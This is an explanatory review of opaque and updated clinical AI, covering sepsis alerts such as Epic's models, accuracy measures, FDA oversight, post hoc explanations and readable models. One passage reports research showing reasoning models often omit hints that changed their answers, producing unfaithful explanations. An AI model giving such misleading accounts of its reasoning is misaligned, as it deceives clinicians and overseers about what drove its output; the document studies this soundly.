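# Opaque and continually updated AI in clinical care: explanation, responsibility and ethical assessment

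## How clinical AI is built, approved, used and changed

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about patients and produces predictions, classifications or text for use in their care. A training procedure derives its rules from past cases, instead of programmers writing them by hand. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on scans and to flag patients who are getting worse, and companies are developing software that drafts whole reports. Much of this software differs from most older medical equipment in two ways. It is often a black box, meaning that the people who need to understand why it produced an output cannot do so. Its makers, their suppliers or the hospital may also change it after clinicians have come to rely on it.

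### From patient records to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss, so sepsis is an obvious condition to try to predict.

The developer of a sepsis alert starts with training data, which consists of records of past admissions. Each record contains measurements such as temperature, heart rate and blood results, and a label showing whether the patient later developed sepsis. A training algorithm uses these records to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which output the model gives for each input. In many kinds of model, the algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The result is a mathematical function that takes a new patient's measurements and returns a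 risk score between 0 and 1.

Someone has to choose a threshold score, say 0.2, at which the software sends an alert to a nurse's or doctor's screen. The clinician then looks at the patient and decides whether to take blood cultures, start antibiotics, wait, or dismiss the alert. The model is the trained function that produces the score, and the system is the model together with its data feeds, threshold, interface and procedures for use. If a hospital raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, it changes the system but not the model, and its staff will immediately get fewer alerts.

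### How often the alerts are right

Of 1,000 hypothetical admissions, 100 have sepsis. A sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger it) and a specificity of 90% (the share of patients without sepsis who do not).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No sepsis | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the system's 170 alerts, 80 are correct, giving a positive predictive value of 47%. Staff notice this measure most because it determines how often responding to an alert is worthwhile. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%. An alert that works tolerably in intensive care can therefore be a nuisance on a general ward, where sepsis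 is less common, even if the model is not at fault.

Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have sepsis. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but it would make the model poorly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.2 would miss patients it used to catch.

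An update can change a model's alerts without changing its AUROC, so a reader who looked only at that figure would miss the change. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) trained a sepsis model on public data to test a method for governing updates. The model was a demonstration and was never used on a ward. It was a random forest, which pools the results of many simple decision trees. The first version, with 8,134 training samples, reached a sensitivity of 72.3%, a specificity of 93.3% and an AUROC of 0.922 on a separate set of 4,067 patients. A later version, retrained on 17,894 samples, had the same AUROC, but its sensitivity was 80.9% and its specificity 88.1%. Applied to the 1,000 admissions above, the first version would give about 72 true alerts and 60 false ones, and the later version about 81 and 107. Nine more patients with sepsis would get an alert, but there would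 also be 47 more false alarms.

### Neural networks, foundation models and generative systems

Many clinical models, especially those that analyze images, are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected nodes. Each node combines the numbers it receives, weighted by the model's parameters, and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. A traditional risk score may have a dozen parameters that a doctor can read off a card, but a large network has millions or billions, and a clinician cannot interpret any of them individually. This is one reason such models are opaque, or "black boxes".

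A foundation model is a very large model that its developer trains on broad data with no single task in mind and others then adapt to particular uses. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a product that uses a foundation model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

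That product marks findings, whereas a generative system produces new content, such as text or images. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit the company to sell the product.

Generative systems are harder to test than a sepsis score. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) points out that developers may design them to give different outputs for the same input, and that their training data are often too large for any developer to know everything in them. Generative systems can also produce false content that looks authentic, which is called hallucination. The FDA gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarise a conversation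 between a doctor and a patient but adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned.

The company that sells such a tool usually did not make the foundation model it runs on. Typically, the tool sends the text of the consultation to a model that another company hosts, then returns the summary to the hospital. If the host replaces its model, the tool may summarise the same consultation differently, even though neither the hospital nor the seller has changed anything. In a 2024 paper, the FDA compares this with older off-the-shelf software, where the device maker "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device's safe performance. The FDA adds that makers may find it hard to learn how the model works or what data went into it.

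In August 2026 the FDA returned to the problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency recognises that the supplier's model may influence a device's refusals, content policies, output format and version control. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that one idea under discussion is a voluntary scheme in which suppliers would file confidential information about their models with the FDA. None of this is policy yet, and the FDA's web page for the paper invites comments until October 19, 2026.

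### What is on the market

A locked system gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately changes it. A continuously learning system keeps updating its parameters from new data during clinical use.

Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation, and in November 2024 the FDA stated that it had "yet to authorize any unlocked AI-enabled device". The reasons are partly commercial. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, note that in the European Union an update may trigger a new assessment of the device, and that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell a static model even where the technology would allow an adaptive one. Locked models can still change, because makers retrain them and release new versions, and hospitals adjust thresholds.

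*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before. The agency authorised 6 of them in 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. All but 61 reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

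The count is a rough guide to how much AI patients encounter. It lags behind authorisations because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out devices until the agency has published a summary of its decision. It also omits software that the law does not treat as a medical device, including certain tools for administrative support, and low-risk products on which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. Mesko adds that no authorised device uses generative AI or a large language model (a generative model for text). That is probably close to the truth, but it relies on what the public summaries disclose. In 2025 the FDA was still asking manufacturers for information that would let it identify language-model functions in a future version of the list.

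A place on the list also does not show that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of each device authorised up to December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. A search of this kind will miss some studies, such as those that refer to a product by another name, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested on these outcomes.

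### Who decides what

At least six parties have a hand in a sepsis alert, and a seventh where the product rests on someone else's foundation model.

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Developer (in device law, the manufacturer) | Which data to train on, what the model predicts, what use to claim for it, when to release a new version |
| Foundation-model supplier | How the underlying model behaves, when to change or withdraw it |
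| Hospital | Whether to buy the system, on which wards to run it, where to set the threshold if the product allows a choice, who must respond to alerts, when to switch it off |
| Clinician | What to do for this patient, with or without an alert |
| Patient | Whether to accept the treatment on offer, whether to take part in a study |
| Regulator | Whether the maker may sell the device for its stated use, which later changes need a new review |
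| Research ethics committee | Whether a study involving patients may go ahead, and what the researchers must tell those patients |

The division is less clear in practice. In the European Union, independent organisations designated by public authorities, called notified bodies, check all but the lowest-risk devices before they go on the market. A hospital can also be the developer. Freyer and colleagues explain that EU law exempts devices that a health institution makes for its own use from this outside check, provided that no equivalent product is on the market and the institution does not sell the device or pass it on. In such a hospital, the same management builds the alert, judges whether it is good enough and is responsible for the result.

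Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. A doctor is accountable to the patient and a professional body, a hospital to its patients and inspectors, and a manufacturer to the regulator. The supplier of a foundation model does not fit easily into this arrangement. It may never have heard of the hospital, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA focuses on the finished device, not the model inside it. The agency has not decided how to divide the work of monitoring a generative device once it is in use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies among the candidates on which the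 agency wants comments.

The system's outputs can be difficult to explain. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis, the system never sent an alert, and the family asks why. The hospital can show that the score was 0.14 and the alert threshold was 0.2, but perhaps nobody there or at the developer can say what in the patient's record kept the score so low.

The family then asks who is to blame. Responsibility is difficult to assign because the doctor, the hospital and the developer each controlled part of what happened and could not see all of the rest. The doctor had no alert to act on. The hospital set the threshold at the level the developer recommended, and the developer had tested the model on patients elsewhere.

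The hospital bought the system because of a study that reported good sensitivity and had ethics approval. The developer has since released two new versions, the hospital has changed its laboratory equipment, and the patients on the ward are older than those in the study. Keeping assessments current is hard even for a locked system, because conditions in the hospital change. In this case, the family's lawyer and the hospital's own safety team have only published figures for a version that was not running on the night the patient died.

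## What is hidden in a black box model, and what explanations can show

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning. Any of these could leave the hospital unable to tell the family why the sepsis score stayed at 0.14. The developer may know the formula and keep it secret. The hospital may have the formula but nobody on its staff who can read it. Or the developer's own engineers may be able to see every parameter and still be unable to explain the score, because there are millions of parameters.

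If a model is opaque because its workings are secret, disclosure solves the problem. If staff lack the expertise to understand it, a hospital can hire a statistician. Neither remedy helps when the opacity comes from the model's scale, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, describe as a mismatch between human reasoning and mathematical optimisation over a great many variables. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model, since the same model can be a black box to a nurse and perfectly clear to its maker.

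### Why this output, and why this model

Even if the developer publishes the formula, experts who study it may still be unable to explain why the model gives a particular output for a particular input (inference opacity) or how the training data produced the model's parameters (training opacity).

We can see what causes each kind of opacity by changing one thing about a model that anyone can follow. A small decision tree might send an alert if heart rate is above 100 and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, is above 2. Its output jumps at these thresholds instead of changing in smooth proportion to the inputs, but the rule is still easy to read. If the tree had a million branches, nobody could follow it, although each branch would be as simple as before. Size alone is therefore enough to cause inference opacity. Small models remain readable even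 when they contain the curved functions found in neural networks, or nodes that correspond to nothing a doctor would recognise, though people often blame these features for the opacity.

Training opacity comes instead from how a model learns its parameters. A neural network usually learns from small random batches of patients, one after another, and the order of the records can change the final parameters. Even a model with only two parameters can be opaque in this way if nobody kept the order. A huge table of frequencies doesn't have this problem, because each number comes from a simple count of past patients, but no one could hold the whole table in mind.

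A radiologist can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on the scan, or by saying that earlier patients with the same picture turned out to have cancer. With an AI system, inference opacity prevents the first kind of answer and training opacity prevents the second. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) adds update opacity, which arises when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

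### The Epic Sepsis Model

A widely used sepsis alert shows that a model can be opaque even when its formula is simple. The American company Epic Systems makes record software that serves 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive, as cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model that ran inside this software. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score, here between 0 and 100. (The penalty keeps the weights small during training.) Anyone with the weights could recompute a patient's score in a spreadsheet, so any opacity the model had came from secrecy.

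Epic disputes even that, saying that customers have "complete transparency" into its sepsis model, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In a statement that TechTarget published, a spokesperson said that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* adds that clinicians can hover over the score to see which parameters it uses. Patients, their families and researchers elsewhere do not have this access. Dinerstein's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* quotes the first independent team to test the model, who wrote that because it was proprietary "only limited information is publicly available about the model's performance".

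That University of Michigan team checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Jercich reports that at an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more sepsis, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, about 7% of those with sepsis.

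Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled the Michigan study with two others and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Two of the three pooled studies cover overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital, so they are not fully independent, but the AUROC at all nine hospitals in the other study was also below Epic's range.

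The most damaging result was that the model's measured accuracy fell when later predictions were excluded. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated the model on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. This is plausible because, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic's developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example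 by ordering antibiotics.

An open formula would have partly exposed the problem. Epic's customers could see that the model's inputs included antibiotics, and a critical reader could have guessed from this that the model would partly repeat what the doctors already thought. But it took tens of thousands of patient records to find out how much of the model's accuracy depended on that repetition.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the ones before. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that it uses 66 inputs, which the developers chose from 900 candidates. The new version is therefore opaque because of its scale as well as its secrecy. Dutta, McMurry and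 colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that full details of its development are available to Epic's customers. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients, so two hospitals that use it may be running different parameters.

The updated sepsis model is also clearly better than the earlier version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

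| | Version 1 (2018) | Version 2 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Weighted sum | Series of decision trees |
| Parameters | Fixed by Epic | Hospital can retrain locally |
| AUROC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2 still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than intended.

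Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as ward staff see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for a locally trained copy with a similar hourly method, which suggests that local training helps, though the hospitals and methods also differed. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

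### How a post hoc explanation works

When a model is too large to read, an engineer can apply a second method to produce a post hoc explanation, an approximate account of the model's output made after the fact.

The usual way to explain an image model's output is a saliency map. The software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does the calculation on one of the network's last layers, so it marks a blurred patch instead of single pixels.

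A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For the patient who died, the explanation might be that the system would have sent an alert if the lactate had been 2.6 instead of 1.9. There are usually many such changes, and some are useless to a doctor, such as the patient being ten years older.

The best-known method for explaining scores based on a list of measurements uses Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

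Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 10% risk for an average patient. It predicts 30% when given only a particular patient's lactate, 15% when given only that patient's heart rate, and 50% when given both.

| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 20 (from 30% to 50%) |
| Heart rate first | 35 (from 15% to 50%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
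| Average | 27.5 | 12.5 |

Lactate gets 27.5 points and heart rate 12.5, and together they make up the full 40-point rise from 10% to 50%. In general, for a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. With 66 inputs, as in Epic's second version, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ sets in all, so practical software estimates the sum or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

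The arithmetic is exact, but a clinician can easily read too much into it, because models that work differently can produce the same explanation. In the example, lactate alone adds 20 points and heart rate alone adds 5, which makes 25. The other 15 points appear only when both are abnormal, and the method splits them equally between the two. A model in which lactate always added 27.5 points and heart rate always added 12.5 would produce the same explanation for this patient. But for a patient with high lactate and no heart rate on record, the first model would give a risk of 30% and the second 37.5%.

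The shares also describe the model's calculation, not the patient's body. A treatment that lowered the lactate would not therefore cut the patient's risk by 27.5 points, because the model has learned which measurements go together with sepsis, not what causes it. The shares also depend on how the software fills in the missing heart rate when it calculates a risk from the lactate alone. It does this perhaps by using values from other patients, and different methods give different shares. Most importantly, the shares add up even when the 50% estimate is wrong.

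Still, this kind of explanation might have helped with Epic's first version. If the largest share had gone to an antibiotic order the doctor had placed an hour earlier, the doctor would have had good reason to ignore the alert.

### The dispute over explanations

If an explanation describes the trained model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, and a viewer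 would have found them just as convincing if the network had been untrained.

Those checks used ordinary photographs and handwritten digits. Arun, Gaw, Singh and colleagues ran similar checks on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They also tested whether the saliency maps found the abnormality and whether they were repeatable. Each of the eight saliency methods failed at least one test.

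In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam point out that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output but not what the model found there. A bright patch over part of the lung could reflect fluid, the outline of the heart or a quirk of the scanner. The doctor has to guess the reason and will tend to assume a sensible one. Hatherley and colleagues use the example of a breast scan to show how much such explanations leave out. Even if the highlighted area looks relevant, the explanation gives a doctor who disagrees with the classification little reason to accept it. They separately object that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explaining how a system reaches a classification such as "high risk" and has neglected justification, meaning reasons to think that the classification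 is correct.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argue that an explanation from a second, simpler model fitted to the black box model's outputs is a rationalisation after the event, and that the understanding it gives is "ersatz". They want regulators to rely on evidence that the system is safe and effective, which is close to the view that reliability is enough.

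Hatherley, now with Munch and Bjerring, answered the critics in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026). They accept that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still give users a functional understanding of the system, help doctors and AI reach more accurate decisions together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about functional understanding seems right, within limits. People use simplified accounts of complicated things all the time, and a rough idea of how a score responds to lactate is better than none. But an approximation that is good on average may be poor for unusual patients, and those are the patients for whom doctors want an explanation. The claim about more accurate decisions needs to be tested by experiment.

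### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test so far. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these, for example, favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers also randomised whether predictions appeared alone or with a heat map. With the biased models, the heat maps often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive viewer had a chance to notice the problem.

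| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This result is compatible with no benefit or a modest one, but not with explanations being a reliable safeguard against a biased model. The study used an online survey, and clinicians may examine a heat map more carefully when the patient is real, or less carefully when the ward is busy.

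*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), by Nagendran, Festor, Komorowski and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment on sepsis treatment, in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Seeing an AI recommendation changed the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanation was were unrelated to whether it had influenced their prescriptions, which is a reason to be wary of surveys in which clinicians say they want explanations.

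*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood, Saria and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation by having 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the image, and others saw a global one, which described how the AI reaches its conclusions in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Every physician received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what explanations add, but neither kind reliably stopped physicians from following bad advice.

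In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur, Lee, Park and colleagues measured how far 63 doctors moved towards a system's advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.50 when doctors saw the result alone, 0.61 with a Shapley chart and 0.73 with a chart and a written clinical explanation. Explanations made the doctors more willing to accept the advice, which is good only if the advice is good. Taken with the other trials, this is worrying because it appears to be easier to persuade people than to help them tell good advice from bad.

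### Models that people can read

If explanations of black boxes are unreliable, one response is to stop building black boxes, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, which would make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output, avoids this problem because the model is its own explanation.

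Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues give a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They modelled the risk of death from pneumonia with a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input (and for some pairs of inputs) and adds the values together. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the training data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The effect of asthma was a separate term in the sum, so the researchers could see it and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records would have learned the same pattern, but it would have been hard to find.

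The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues quote the US defence research agency DARPA, which in 2016 described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and readability, and the philosopher Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". On this view, if a black box catches more cancers, patients will die when doctors use a simpler model because they can understand it.

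How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. For tables of measurements, the loss is often small or nil. In the pneumonia study, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest. Christodoulou, Ma, Collins and colleagues, in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (2019), examined 71 studies. In the comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance between logistic regression and more complex methods was zero. The complex methods performed better only in comparisons with weaker designs.

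Simplifying a model without losing performance is harder when it works with images. Donnelly, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, in *AsymMirai* (2024), built a simplified version of Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Their version bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast, which a radiologist can check by eye. Its AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. People would disagree about whether that loss is acceptable.

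The two versions of Epic's model are poor evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance. The less readable version performs better, but Epic also changed the definition of sepsis that the model learned to predict, dealt with earlier criticisms of its method and let hospitals train it on local data. A better comparison would test a readable model with the same advantages on the same patients, but nobody has published one.

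Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a readable model can benefit patients more even where the trade-off between accuracy and readability is real, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with an output as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a black box flags 85 of 100 patients with a disease and doctors act on 60% of those flags, while a readable model flags 80 and doctors act on 75%. The black box leads to treatment for 51 patients and the readable model for 60. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves, and did not need it to be very accurate.

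Some evidence suggests that doctors may not respond better to a model they can read, which is a weak point in the case for readable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. The study didn't test experts or diagnosis, but it suggests that the strongest reason to use readable models is that developers and hospital reviewers can find problems like the asthma term before a system goes into use, not that a busy doctor will spot them at the bedside.

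### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can generate an explanation of why it suggested a diagnosis, but nothing guarantees that the facts it mentions are the ones that determined its answer. It may write a fluent paragraph about the fever, the blood count and the recent surgery, yet it generates that paragraph in the same way as any other text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the facts it mentions are the ones that determined the answer.

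Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without examining the model's internal workings. They change one fact in the case, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes but the explanation never mentioned sex, the explanation omitted a fact that influenced the answer. An explanation can also be unfaithful if it emphasizes a fact, such as the blood count, that makes no difference to the answer when changed. Matton, Ness, Guttag and Kıcıman turned this test into a measure in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), using a second language model to rewrite the cases realistically and a statistical model to estimate the effect of each fact. On medical exam questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

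Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints at the answer into general knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a clinic, a referring doctor's guess in the notes might act as a hint. A system that adopted the guess and then wrote an independent-looking argument for it would have the same fault as Epic's first version, but its output would be more convincing.

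*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models often answered medical questions about images correctly even with the image removed, and that they could produce convincing but flawed reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies, so the rates may be out of date. The test still works on any model, and a hospital could run it on its own cases before letting staff rely on the reasons a system gives.

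## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

A hospital that distrusts explanations of a black box could instead require proof that the system works. Doctors already accept many drugs on this basis. Alex John London made the best-known case for this policy in 2019, and others have since tried to specify when a system's reliability gives a doctor good grounds to believe an output that nobody can explain.

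### London's argument

London's argument rests on four premises:

1. Doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows.
2. Medical theories about why a treatment ought to work are often wrong.
3. Careful testing can show that something works even when nobody can say why.
4. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it harms patients.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation.

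Doctors do use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years without a settled account of why it helps. But not knowing how a drug works differs from not knowing why a model recommended it for a particular patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium can look up the trials, see what illness the participants had, how old they were and how many improved, and judge whether the patient resembles them. When a model gives a recommendation without an explanation, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient produced it.

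How much this difference matters depends on the system. A model that answers one fixed question, such as whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer, can be tested in a trial, as lithium was, and the doctor can check whether the patient resembles the women who took part. A system that may recommend any of several hundred treatments will recommend some for uses that no trial has examined, and a success rate averaged over all its recommendations is weak evidence about any one of them. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer another comparison, with MRI scanners, which doctors use without fully understanding them. But a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret, whereas a risk score is already an interpretation.

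London supports the second premise with examples from medical history. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

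These are failures of theories about disease, but someone who asks for an explanation of a model usually wants to know which inputs drive its output. Nobody needed a correct theory of sepsis to see that Epic's first model took antibiotic orders into account. London replies to the asthma and pneumonia example that the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. London concludes that hospitals should restrict each system to the task on which it has proved accurate. That is good advice, but the researchers found that the model was unsuited to this decision by reading the model. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because those records contained it too.

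London sets a high standard for the testing in the third premise, requiring several data sets from different settings, prospective trials against standard care with outcomes that matter to patients, and further audits as conditions change. Lunde found that researchers had tested hardly any authorised devices on such outcomes. If this standard is applied, the argument justifies far fewer black boxes than companies now sell.

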